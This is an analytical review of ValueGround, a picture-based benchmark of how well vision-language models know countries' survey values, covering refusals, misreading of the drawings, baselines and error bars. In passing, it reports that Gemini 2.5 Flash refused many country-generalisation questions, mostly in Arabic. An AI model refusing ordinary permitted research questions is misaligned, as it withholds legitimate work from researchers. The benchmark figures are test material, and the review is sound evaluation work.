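A model may decline to generalise about a country, answer that both pictures fit, or reply in a form that the scoring program can't read. Wang and colleagues leave such cases out of the accuracy figure. This hardly affects their results, since each model has 5,730 scored cases, exactly two pairs for each of the 2,865 usable combinations of country and question.

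Refusals were a bigger problem for Wedgwood and colleagues. With the prediction prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a usable answer to only 79.0% of questions, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4. Its refusals were concentrated in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, Russian and Hindi. Gemini's top alignment score of 0.075 therefore covers fewer questions than GPT-5.4's 0.073, and the questions it skipped may have been the difficult ones.

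ValueGround may avoid refusals because its prompt is in English, asks for one of two letters and presents the task as an impartial evaluation. It also uses a newer Gemini model, so the prompt may not be the reason. Translating the prompt could bring refusals back.

Leaving refusals out of the score can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions and gets 75% of those right. If it would have got half of the rest right by guessing, its accuracy on all questions would be 0.80·75% + 0.20·50% = 70%. Counting every refusal as wrong would give 60%. Researchers should report the number of refusals for each country along with the score, because a model that refuses mostly on questions about Nigeria or Turkey could appear to know those countries better than it does.

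## How well do models do, and why worse with pictures than with words?

In the revised version of ValueGround, from May 2026, the six models pick the correct drawing 62.6% of the time on average. When Wang and colleagues give the endpoints in words instead, the models are right 72.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on either test. On the matching check, which doesn't involve a country, the average is 86.5%.

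Google's Gemini 3 Flash does best on the picture task, at 70.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini comes second, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 comes last at 56.7%, not far above guessing. The other three are open models: Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2. The United States is the easiest country (68.8% on average across the models) and Mexico is the hardest (58.1%).

The pictures explain only part of the models' errors. The models get about 27% of the questions wrong in words, and a little under half of their wrong picture choices are on questions they also get wrong in words.

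The use of pictures also doesn't explain why some countries are harder than others. When models are given pictures instead of words, their scores fall by about 15 percentage points for the United States and Great Britain, but only 11 for Russia and 9 for India. Models score higher on the United States than on Mexico, and this gap is, if anything, slightly larger with words. Each model also tends to do well with pictures on the same countries where it does well with words. Across the 13 countries, the correlation between the two scores is 0.94 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.90 for Gemini 3 Flash, though only 0.55 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

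All six models are among their makers' smaller or cheaper ones, and newer models seem to have no published ValueGround scores. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on 42 models, replacing words in exam questions with pictures. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost 10.1 percentage points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Stronger models may therefore lose less on ValueGround too, but even the best of the 42 lost 4.2 points.

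### Two versions of the same test

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported higher scores on both tests that use pictures:

| Average accuracy (%) | Picture task | Text-only control | Matching check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 65.8 | 72.8 | 92.8 |
| Revised version | 62.6 | 72.8 | 86.5 |

The first version had one contrast pair per question, made with Gemini models. The revision adds a second pair, made with OpenAI's models, and averages scores over the two. It also replaces GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.4 mini, so the averages across models are not strictly comparable between versions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are in both versions. Gemini 3 Flash's picture score fell from 75.5% to 70.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell only from 57.7% to 56.7%.

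If the Gemini-made pairs stayed the same, then by subtraction the models would have been right about 59% of the time on the new OpenAI-made pairs, compared with 66% on the Gemini-made ones. On the matching check, the figures would be about 80% and 93%. This rough inference suggests that the choice of image generator can move a score by six or seven points. That is more than the gap between Qwen3-VL and either Gemma or Mistral in the first version, which was under five points.

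The revised paper gives two figures for the average drop from words to pictures. In one table it is 10.2 points, from 72.8% to 62.6%. In another it is 12.0, which matches the figures on reversals. For Gemini 3 Flash, the drop is 9.8 points by the first method and 12.3 by the second. The results should agree, because they compare the same models on the same questions and countries. If 12.0 and the text-only score are both correct, the average on the picture task would be closer to 61%.

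GPT-5.4 mini's text-only score is 72.2%, exactly what GPT-5 mini scored in the first version. This could be a coincidence, or Wang and colleagues may have reused the older model's answers. If they did, the drop and the reversals reported for GPT-5.4 mini would compare GPT-5 mini's answers in the text-only test with GPT-5.4 mini's answers in the picture test.

### Testing the models that made the pictures

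The two best models on the picture task, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, are also the two that planned, checked and judged the pictures, which could give them an advantage. If Gemini 3 Flash could not interpret a drawing, it was likely to reject it as critic or judge, and the generator would try again. A drawing that only Claude or Mistral could not interpret would not have been rejected for that reason before human review.

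The drop in Gemini's score after the OpenAI-made pairs were added fits this explanation. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the new drawings were harder to read and Gemini's high score had more room to fall. Claude was already close to guessing, so harder drawings could not lower its score much.

There is some evidence that the advantage is not the main reason for the ranking. In the first version of the test, a Gemini model built every pair, yet GPT-5 mini still came second with 70.3%. GPT-5 mini also passed the matching check on 98.2% of pairs, almost as many as Gemini 3 Flash (99.6%). Gemini 3 Flash also leads by more than seven points in the text-only control, where familiarity with the pictures cannot help.

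Hua and colleagues tested for a similar bias. They first filtered their questions with a Gemini model, then repeated two of the filtering steps with GPT-5 mini. The nine models they compared kept the same ranking, but Gemini 3 Flash's loss from pictures grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, while GPT-5.1's grew only from 7.7 to 8.5. The gap between their losses therefore shrank from 3.5 points to 0.8, although Gemini had drawn the pictures both times. Filtering questions with a model related to one being tested may distort the gaps between models even if it doesn't change their ranking.

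ValueGround could check for this by reporting each model's score separately for the two sets of pairs. If Gemini did better on Gemini-made pairs and GPT on OpenAI-made ones, while the other four models scored equally well on both sets, the overlap would be the likely cause.

### When a model contradicts itself

An average score can hide how often individual answers change. If a model gets 10 questions wrong in words and 10 different ones wrong in pictures, its score is the same both times, but its answers differ on 20 questions. Wang and colleagues therefore count reversals between words and pictures. They call a reversal harmful if the answer in words was right and beneficial if it was wrong.

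The revised version has these rates, in per cent. The last column gives the harmful reversals as a share of all reversals.

| Model | Correct in words | Reversals | Harmful | Beneficial | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 22.0 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 22.5 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.7 | 29.7 | 21.2 | 8.6 | 71 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72.8 | 34.0 | 24.3 | 9.7 | 71 |
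| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 35.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9 | 38.7 | 26.8 | 11.8 | 69 |

Harmful reversals are more common for every model and in every country. This would happen even if switching to pictures changed answers at random, because a model that is mostly right has more right answers than wrong ones to change. If a model is correct on 73% of questions in words, about 73% of random reversals will be harmful. The imbalance alone therefore doesn't show that the switch systematically pushes models away from the survey's answers, although Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of this.

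The real figures come very close to this. For all six models, the harmful share is below the text-only accuracy, but by no more than five points. So the cause of the reversals seems to have little to do with which answer is correct. Models could produce this pattern by misreading the drawings or simply by answering inconsistently.

Some inconsistency is likely, because models can give different answers to an identical question. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 10% of the medical questions that Paruchuri and colleagues repeated unchanged. ValueGround has no such baseline. If a model also reversed its answers to 10% of the survey questions when asked them twice in words, pictures would account for only about half of Gemini's 22.5% reversal rate.

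Gemma's reversal on the Brazilian question about wives who earn more than their husbands does not seem to come from misreading the drawings. Its explanation for choosing the uncomfortable couple correctly describes tension over the woman's success in that drawing and acceptance and collaboration in the other, and calls the other drawing less representative of Brazil.

Gemma assessed a different claim when the options were pictures. In words, it rejected strong agreement as an outdated view. With the pictures, it wrote that a wife's higher income "can be a source of friction", a much weaker claim than the survey's "almost certain to cause problems". Many people who disagree with the survey item would accept the weaker claim, and the drawing cannot show "almost certain". Gemma wrote its explanation after its choice, so this may not be the real reason, but the drawing does make the mistake easy.

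Wang and colleagues checked whether reversals happen mainly where a country's label is weak. They divided the combinations of country and question into five equal groups by midpoint margin, the distance between a country's average answer and the middle of the scale.

| Midpoint margin | Reversals, first version (%) | Reversals, revised version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000–0.061 | 29.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.061–0.126 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
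| 0.126–0.205 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| 0.205–0.304 | 20.8 | 28.0 |
| 0.304–0.497 | 17.2 | 30.1 |

In the first version, reversals became steadily rarer as the country's answer became clearer, with the odds falling by about 19% for each extra 0.1 of margin. This makes sense if models are less confident about countries with a weak preference, so that a small change in format is enough to change their answer. In the revised version, the decline was much smaller, and the rate rose again in the group with the clearest answers.

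The new drawings are the most likely cause. If the Gemini-made pairs stayed the same, the models must have reversed on about 43% of the clearest cases with the OpenAI-made pairs, more than in any other group. A few bad pairs could cause this, because most countries lean strongly the same way on many questions, so a drawing that models read the wrong way round would produce reversals in many countries. Counting reversals for each question would show whether a few drawings are responsible.

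### How much is misreading?

The simplest explanation for the lower picture scores is that models sometimes mistake one drawing for the other. The matching check gives a rough estimate of how much this affects the scores.

Assume that a model picks the right endpoint for a country 72.8% of the time, as it does in words, and that it reads 86.5% of the pairs correctly. Assume also that misreading has nothing to do with how well it knows the country. The model then gets the right picture in two ways. It can know the right endpoint and read the pair correctly, or it can expect the wrong endpoint and mix up the drawings, so that the two errors cancel out:

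0.865 × 0.728 + 0.135 × 0.272 = 0.666.

Misreading alone would therefore reduce accuracy from 72.8% to 66.6%, or about 6 of the 10 points the models lose. The other 4 points (nearly 6 if the true drop is 12.0) need another explanation.

The same calculation works for single models. This table uses the first version, where each model's scores come from one set of pairs. The fourth column shows the picture score we would expect from misreading alone.

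| Model | Text-only control | Matching check | Expected picture score | Actual picture score | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 99.6 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.2 | 98.2 | 71.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.7 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 91.1 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 2.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9 | 83.5 | 64.0 | 57.7 | 6.3 |

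On average, about 4 points of the drop remain unexplained here too, nearly the same as before, although the total drop was 7 points in the first version and 10 in the revised one. So the extra drop with the second set of drawings seems to come almost entirely from more misreading.

Wang and colleagues attribute less of the gap to misreading the pictures. Even on pairs that a model matched correctly, they find that it does 7.7 points worse with pictures than with words (6.6 in the first version). They conclude that models can usually detect the contrast and have the relevant information about the country, and that the main difficulty is combining the two.

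One objection to this argument is that the matching check has only two possible answers, so a model that cannot tell the drawings apart will still pass half the time. If all the failures (13.5%) are unlucky guesses, there should be about as many lucky ones, which would make up roughly one in six of the correctly matched pairs. On those pairs, the model would also be guessing in the picture task and would score 50% instead of 73%. This alone would account for 3.6 of the 7.7 points, again leaving about 4 unexplained.

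The more serious objection is that the matching check supplies the two sentences, which make the drawings easier to interpret, so the true misreading rate in the picture task is probably higher than 13.5%. By the formula above, a rate of about 22% would explain the whole 10-point drop.

Other evidence suggests the estimate may be too high for some models. In the first version, Wang and colleagues also report picture scores for the pairs a model failed to match. If Claude had consistently read these pairs the wrong way round, it would have been right only about 29% of the time. It was right 54.4% of the time, which looks more like guessing, and Mistral scored 52.9%. These two results fit the estimate, because guessing on 27% of pairs lowers the score by the same amount as reading 13.5% of them backwards.

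But Gemma scored 60.7% on its failed pairs, and Qwen3-VL scored 65.9%, almost the same as on the pairs it had matched correctly (66.5%). Qwen3-VL may have interpreted these drawings well enough and failed the check for some other reason, such as the check's unusual answer format, which requires assigning each image to a sentence. Qwen3-VL failed only about 17 pairs, so the similarity between its two scores could also be due to chance.

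The assumption that misreading is unrelated to country knowledge is fairly well supported. If abstract questions are both hard to draw and hard to answer, the models should have lower text-only accuracy on the pairs they failed to match. Claude's text-only accuracy is about 71% on its failed pairs, the same as on the rest.

### What else could lower the score?

If misreading explains 6 points, the other 4 may come from models failing to combine the country with the picture, as Wang and colleagues propose. The best evidence for this is Gemini 3 Flash. In the first version, it matched all but one of the 224 pairs but still did 4.5 points worse with pictures than with words. However, GPT-5 mini lost only 1.9 points, so a model that reads the drawings well does not have to lose much.

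ValueGround infers this failure from the part of the gap between words and pictures that its two control tests don't explain, rather than measuring it directly. Other causes could contribute to that part, such as the change of claim in the Brazilian example or the long rule about what to ignore, which only the picture prompt includes.

A preference for pleasant pictures could also lower the score, especially on questions where the correct endpoint has the gloomier drawing. The Brazilian reversal is evidence against this explanation, since Gemma switched from the pleasant drawing to the tense one. But one example is not enough to decide whether models have this preference, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often each model chooses the more pleasant drawing.

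The text-only control may also be easier because its wording appears in published survey results. These tables put phrases such as "trust completely" next to percentages for each country, so a model that saw them in training could recognise the wording of an endpoint and recall the result. The drawings are new and would not prompt this recall. Part of the gap between words and pictures would then come from remembered survey results rather than difficulty interpreting the drawings.

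### The same content as text and as an image

Models also give different answers in words and in pictures when the subject has nothing to do with values. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) showed 15 models the same questions as text, as an image of that text, and as a mix of the two. They counted only questions that the model could copy out from the image without a mistake. The share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all three versions ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across models.

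Almost all the models did better with text than with pictures. The Gemma and GPT models still did better with text on newly written systems of equations, which they could not have seen in training. So familiarity with published test questions cannot fully explain the difference, at least for equations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the two most consistent models in that test, at 90.3%, but in ValueGround it reverses more often than any other model. A model can evidently handle an image of a sentence well and still have trouble with a drawing that represents it. Claude's low score on the matching check also suggests this.

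Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that many models reason less when a question comes as an image, which may explain why a model can read the text in an image and still get the answer wrong. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer when the questions were text and only 32 when they were images, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. After the researchers trained it on its own longer solutions, its accuracy with images rose to 92.7%.

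Shortened reasoning probably explains little of the gap in ValueGround. Its questions need few steps, and on school science questions, which also tend to need few steps, the same Qwen model lost less than one point. In the published example, Gemma gives its answer letter first in both settings, so the pictures have no visible reasoning to cut short. The effect could still matter for models that reason internally before they reply.

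The appearance of the text also matters. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 15.2 points when questions were shown as images of text, but large or standard type nearly eliminated the loss. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, with handwriting the worst. This makes it less surprising that a second set of drawings lowered the scores in ValueGround.

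Hua and colleagues' test is closer to ValueGround because it uses pictures of things instead of pictures of text. They replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with images, and all 42 models did worse, by 19.6 points on average. Two annotators could usually tell what the images showed, picking the right concept from four options for 92% and 89% of a sample.

The researchers then tested nine of the models to find the source of the loss. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the presence of images alone did not cause the loss. Replacing each word with an image of the same word lowered accuracy only slightly for most models. For seven of the nine, between 73% and 95% of the loss appeared only when a real picture replaced the image of the word, so these models mainly have trouble getting from a picture to its meaning.

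ValueGround requires a harder version of this step because its survey endpoints are opinions, whereas Hua and colleagues replaced mainly concrete nouns and left out abstract ideas. Even so, performance dropped more in subjects such as history and law than in mathematics and physics for the models they tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. It widened the gap by about three points for one small Qwen model and narrowed it by about as much for a larger one.

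*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is the closest match in subject. It presents moral dilemmas as text, as a caption describing a picture, or as the picture itself. Models had clear preferences in text, such as saving people over animals and the young over the old, but these nearly vanished with pictures. Models were also more willing to accept intentional harm and selfish choices with captions than with text, and even more willing with pictures.

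The captions are useful for interpreting ValueGround because they describe the scene but require no vision. Any change in score between text and caption must therefore come from describing a concrete situation instead of stating the choice abstractly. If the same effect occurs with survey questions, even a model that interpreted the pictures perfectly would still lose some of the points.

Van Sprang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They found that a model tends to be more consistent when its internal representations of matching text and images are more alike, and they suggest that distance between these representations causes the inconsistency. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, give a reason to be careful with such conclusions. They gave three models that accept sound as well as images the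 same questions with either a recording or a picture.

Part of each model's internal state predicted whether its two answers would differ. But when Cho and Park altered that part, the answers hardly changed. They could make the answers disagree only by altering a different part, which represents the model's current answer, for just the recording or just the picture. A signal that predicts reversals in ValueGround might likewise have no role in causing them.

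### Controls that would separate the explanations

Most of these methods would work with the drawings that ValueGround already has. Each of the following controls changes one thing about the picture task:

| Control | What the model gets | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Printed endpoints | country, question, and each endpoint sentence as an image of text | a score near 73% would rule out image input itself as the cause |
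| Scene descriptions | country, question, and a neutral description of each drawing | a score near 63% would put the blame on the scenes, not on vision |
| Labelled drawings | country, question, both drawings, and the endpoint each one stands for | a score well below 73% would mean that the drawings distort the judgment even when their meaning is clear |
| Unaided reading | question and both drawings, with no country and no endpoints | the share of misread pairs would replace the 13.5% in the estimate |

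The descriptions would have to stay close to what is visible. "A man and a woman sit apart and look away from each other" is neutral, while "a couple quarrels over money" interprets the drawing. The control with labelled drawings is also informative in only one direction. A score of 73% would prove little, because a model could reach it by reading the labels and ignoring the drawings.

Unaided reading would be the most useful of the four. Models would take the test proposed for human viewers, with coders matching their descriptions to the endpoints. If models misread about 22% of the pairs without the sentences, misreading would be enough to explain the whole drop, without assuming that models fail to combine country and picture. If the figure stayed near 13.5%, a failure to combine them would become a much stronger explanation. Because the test leaves out the country, it would need only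 2,688 answers (448 pairs for each of six models), compared with more than 34,000 in the picture task.

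## How much of the score depends on knowing the country?

A model can answer many of ValueGround's questions correctly without using the country's name. If the averages of all 13 countries on a question are nearer to the same endpoint, the same picture is correct for every country. This is likely for a question about how important family is in people's lives, because it is hard to think of a country whose average would be nearer to "not at all important".

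### Why 50% is the wrong yardstick

Random guessing scores 50%, but a model that ignores the country can do much better than that. Take an invented test with 10 questions and 13 countries, which gives 130 answers to score. On six questions, all 13 countries have the same label. On the other four, eight countries have one label and five have the opposite one. Someone who knows the more common label for each question, and gives it for every country, gets all 78 answers right on the shared questions and 32 of 52 on the split ones:

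(78 + 32) / 130 = 84.6%.

The country-blind baseline is the best score available to anyone who answers each question the same way for all countries. To calculate it, researchers count the countries on each side of every question, add up the larger count from each question, and divide by the total number of labels. With 13 countries the sides can't be equal, so the baseline is at least 7/13, or 53.8%, if every country has a label. Claude Haiku 4.5's 56.7% on the picture task is less than three points above this minimum.

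The real baseline for ValueGround is probably well above the minimum, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many of their 224 questions have the same label in all 13 countries. If the baseline were as high as in the invented test, none of the six models would reach it, even when the endpoints are given in words.

A score below the baseline would not prove that a model ignores the country. In the invented test, a model that knows every country perfectly but misreads the drawings for three of the shared questions gets the same total as one that never uses the country's name:

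| Answerer | Right on shared questions | Right on split questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the more common label | 78 of 78 | 32 of 52 | 84.6% |
| Ignores the country and is sometimes wrong about the common label | 65 of 78 | 26 of 52 | 70.0% |
| Knows every country but misreads three pairs | 39 of 78 | 52 of 52 | 70.0% |

A model could in principle score Gemini 3 Flash's 70.2% on the picture task with or without using knowledge of the country. ValueGround's other two settings don't settle which Gemini does, because a model that ignores the country can do just as well in the text-only control, and the matching check doesn't involve a country.

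Wang and colleagues seem to have run a test that would help answer this question. Both versions of their paper mention a "country-context ablation" (an ablation removes or changes one part of a set-up to measure how much it matters), but only to explain that the team left it out of a comparison between words and pictures because they ran it on the picture task alone. Neither version describes what they changed or gives a result.

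### Measuring country knowledge directly

The simplest improvement is to score only the questions on which countries have different labels. In the invented test, the two models that score 70% would then get different scores, because one gets half of these questions right and the other gets all of them right. But always giving the more common label still scores 32 out of 52, or 61.5%, so random guessing is still the wrong baseline.

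Researchers can correct this by calculating accuracy separately for the countries on each side of a question and averaging the two figures. This average is usually called balanced accuracy. A model that gives the same answer for every country gets 100% on one side and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whichever answer it gives. A model that is right for six of the eight countries on one side and three of the five on the other gets (75% + 60%)/2 = 67.5%.

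Balanced accuracy is less reliable when far more countries have one label than the other. If 12 countries have one label and Japan has the other, half the score for that question depends on Japan alone. Japan may also be the exception only because its average fell just past the midpoint, as it did on labour unions. It would therefore make sense to leave out labels based on averages very close to the midpoint and to combine results over many questions.

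Another measure compares a model's answers for two countries on the same question. If the countries have opposite labels, as Britain and Turkey do on trust in people of another nationality, a model can get both right only by changing its answer in the right direction.

| Answerer | Opposite labels: both right | Opposite labels: both wrong | Same label: answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the country | 0% | 0% | 0% |
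| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Knows every country | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is meant to detect models that exaggerate the differences between countries. A model that always gave opposite answers for Kenya and Germany would do well on questions where their labels differ, but it would also change its answer where the labels agree.

Researchers can also name one country in the prompt and score the answer against another country's label. If the score hardly falls, the country's name contributed little to it. ValueGround would need no new model runs for this test, because it uses the same drawings in the same order for every country. For example, each model's existing answers for Turkey can be scored against Germany's labels.

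Even a model with perfect knowledge would lose only part of its score after a random swap. In the invented test, two different countries share a label on an average of 48.7% of the split questions, so the perfect model would fall from 100% to 79.5%. A drop of 10 points would therefore be about half of the largest possible effect.

Removing the country from the prompt shows what a model answers by default. This takes only 448 new answers per model, one for each pair of drawings, and researchers can score them against all 13 sets of labels. But without a country, "typical value orientation" could mean that of humanity, the user's country or the model's makers. Testing several wordings, such as "in a typical country" and "among people worldwide", would show how much the default answers depend on the phrase.

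### What tests in words have found

At least two text-only tests based on the World Values Survey include a comparison of this kind. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models how someone from a given country would answer, and used the probability of each option to predict the share of people who chose it. They then repeated the test, swapping the right country for a randomly chosen one. They ran both versions before and after training the models on real survey results, and tested the trained models on countries or questions that were not in the training data.

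The scores below measure how similar the predicted and real shares are, where 1 is a perfect match. They are averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results for each model.

| | Right country | Random country | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.005 |
| After training | 0.816 | 0.789 | 0.026 |

Before training, the models did almost as well with the wrong country as with the right one, and one small Qwen model did slightly better. Training raised the average score by 0.109, but about three quarters of that gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Most of what the models learned was therefore how people answer such questions in general. (In their text, Cao and colleagues give losses of 3.7% and 16.7%, which do not match their results table. They are closer to the totals for all seven models than to the averages.)

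Similarity between countries could explain part of a small loss, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Cao and colleagues found that the predictions of all their models, trained or not, varied less between countries than people's real answers did. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared groups of respondents in the same survey. Answers differed more than twice as much between countries as between men and women. They also differed more between countries than between age, education or income groups.

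Wedgwood and colleagues provide the other comparison, because their alignment scores start from each model's answer with no country named. Naming the country changed the answers of their larger and newer models much more. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.261 on the scale from 0 to 1, for a gain of only 0.073, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved by 0.209, for a gain of 0.019. Some answers moved in the wrong direction or too far. A high rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of country knowledge unless the changes also bring the answers closer to the survey.

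The gains also varied by subject. For Qwen3-235B, the gain was 0.187 on religion and science but slightly below zero on trust and institutions. A picture test should report its figure for country knowledge by topic as well as overall, because a single figure could hide such differences.

Neither result transfers directly to ValueGround. The models it tests are mostly newer than those Cao and colleagues tested and smaller than those Wedgwood and colleagues used. They also had to choose between drawings. But both results give reason to expect that much of the score does not depend on the country's name.

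### Why are the United States, Germany and Britain easiest?

In the first version of ValueGround, the models did best on Great Britain (73.1%), the United States (73.0%) and Germany (72.4%), and worst on Russia, Mexico and Brazil, all at about 60%. The models may have learned more about the first three countries because more of their training text covers them. Or they may have a default answer to each question that they give for most countries, and these defaults happen to be correct more often for Britain, Germany and the United States.

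The default explanation requires no knowledge of the country. Suppose the same eight countries are on the majority side of all four split questions in the invented test. Someone who always gives the more common label scores 100% for each of those eight countries and 60% for each of the other five.

A fairly modest lean toward the United States' labels could produce the 10.7-point gap between the United States and Mexico in the revised version. Suppose the two countries have opposite labels on 60 of the 224 questions, and a model gives the same answers for both. If its answers match the United States on 42 of the 60 questions and Mexico on 18, it gets 24 more questions right for the United States, which is 10.7% of 224.

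Models do well on mostly the same countries in words and in pictures. Stable knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could using the same defaults in both settings.

Other research finds that models do better on richer or better-documented countries. Jian and colleagues had nine open models answer 160 survey questions as people of a given age, sex, education or income in 59 countries, then compared the results with survey respondents' answers. The match was closer for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries, and the main pattern was the same in a second international survey. Abels and colleagues found that simple prompts worked relatively well for countries such as Britain and much worse for those that are rare in training data. Prompts that described people's values helped most for countries such as Ghana.

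Both explanations predict these results, because both imply that models lack knowledge of Ghana or Mexico, or at least fail to use it. The explanations differ on whether models have any special knowledge of Britain. If models do, naming Britain should help a lot.

Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming the country helped very little for Britain and the United States. It brought GPT-5.4's predictions only 0.010 closer to the survey for Britain and 0.025 for the United States, compared with 0.093 for India and an average of 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. For Britain, Canada and the United States, only about a quarter of Qwen's answers improved, while about 40% got worse. They suggest that these countries are hard because they need only small and selective adjustments, which implies that the models' usual answers already fit them fairly well. This is good evidence for the default explanation,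 although it comes from other models and from answers in words.

Defaults can't fully explain the results in ValueGround. If a model ignored the country, it would choose the same sentence and the same drawing for all 13 countries. Its answers in words and pictures would disagree on the same questions each time, and its reversal rate would be almthe same for every country. In the first version, however, the average reversal rate ranged from 18.3% for Germany to 29.2% for Russia. The country's name must therefore affect the models' choices in words, pictures or both, though it may not improve them.

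The run without a country would separate the explanations most clearly. These invented results show two ways of arriving at the same final scores:

| | United States, no country named | United States, named | Mexico, no country named | Mexico, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults fit the United States | 68% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Better knowledge of the United States | 56% | 69% | 56% | 58% |

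In the first row, the model's default answers are already close to American opinion and naming the United States adds almost nothing to its score, while naming Mexico raises the score considerably. The score for Mexico therefore depends more on knowledge of the country, even though it is lower. In the second row, the default answers fit both countries equally well, and the difference in scores comes from the model's knowledge of Americans.

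Both explanations may well be partly right, because a model could get both its defaults and its best country knowledge from the same English-language text. They call for different remedies, though. More training material about Mexico would help a model that lacks the facts, but it would help less if the model already has them and keeps falling back on its default.

### How large are the error bars?

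Each model has 5,730 scored answers on the picture task. If all of them were independent, the 95% margin of error for Qwen3-VL's score of 62.3% would be about 1.3 points either way.

But the answers are not independent, because the same 224 questions recur for every country. If a model mixes up the two drawings in a pair, it can lose points in all 13 countries. In the extreme case, a model would get each question either right for every country or wrong for every country. The test would then contain only 224 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin of error would be about 6 points.

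The true margin lies between these limits and depends on how strongly the answers to the same question go together. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Each question has about 25.6 scored answers, so the smaller margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (25.6 − 1) · r).

If r were 0.3, the factor would be 2.9 and the margin would be about 3.6 points, about the same as the difference between Gemini 3 Flash (70.2%) and GPT-5.4 mini (66.6%).

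Researchers can calculate the error bar without guessing r. They draw 224 questions at random from the list, allowing repeats, and keep all the answers that belong to each one. They recalculate the score from those answers, and repeat the draw and the calculation a few thousand times. The error bar is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The same procedure works for balanced accuracy and for the loss after a swap.

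When two models are compared, the recalculated figure should be the difference between their scores. Both models answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers both scores, and this effect partly cancels out in the difference. A lead of 3.6 points could therefore be reliable even if the error bars of the two scores overlap.

Differences between countries also need to be compared with chance. In the example with 60 opposite labels, if the model's fixed answers matched the United States or Mexico by chance, the gap between the two countries' scores could still easily reach seven points in either direction. The real gap of 10.7 points is larger, but it is also the widest of the 78 gaps between pairs of the 13 countries, and the widest of many gaps is more likely to be large by chance than a single gap chosen in advance.

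The wider margins are needed for generalising to other questions about values. A claim about only these 224 questions and these drawings has no sampling error from the choice of questions. Its remaining uncertainty comes mainly from survey error in the labels and from models that answer differently when asked again. Most people who read that one model "knows cultural values" better than another will take it as a general claim, which needs the wider margins.

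## What do other image-based value tests measure?

In ValueGround, a picture stands for an answer to a survey question. Other tests use a picture to show which culture a question is about, ask the model to judge what a picture shows, or ask it to write a story based on one. Depending on the test, a good result can mean that a model predicts a population's opinions well, that it recognises a country's food and buildings, or that it shares the moral judgments of the people who labelled the pictures.

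### Pictures that replace a country's name

*Beyond Words* tests whether a picture from a country works as well as the country's name. The team put World Values Survey questions to three sizes of the LLaVA model, with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). In one version, the prompt names one of ten countries without an image. In the other, the model sees a picture of a country's food, buildings or traditions, guesses the country, and answers as someone who lives there. In both versions, the model chooses from the survey's written answers.

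The score compares the probability that the model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so a higher score means a closer match. The score uses much more of the survey than ValueGround's binary label, but it does not account for the order of the answers. If everyone in a country chose "agree strongly", a model that puts all its probability on "agree" scores as low as one that puts it all on "disagree strongly".

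These are the averages over the ten countries:

| Model size | Country named, no image | Image, country not named |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.570 | 0.572 |
| 34 billion | 0.690 | 0.700 |
| 72 billion | 0.653 | 0.665 |

Replacing the name with a picture affected the answers but didn't reliably improve them. It never changed a country's overall score by more than 0.03, but the changes within single topics were much larger. With the smallest model, pictures raised Nigeria's score on social values by 44% and lowered China's score on gender and LGBTQ questions by 31%.

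The small overall difference may come from how the team chose the pictures. They kept only those whose country LLaVA could identify, and they prompted the model to guess the place before answering. The model may therefore have used each picture mainly to infer the country's name. The main comparison also lacks a version that gives no country, so a score of 0.70 could largely reflect how people everywhere answer these questions.

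A second set of pictures shows families from eight countries at different income levels. The prompt for these pictures instructs the model to consider people's appearance and clothing, which ValueGround's prompt forbids. For the lower-income countries, pictures raised the largest model's score on politics by 28% and lowered its score on international affairs by 19%.

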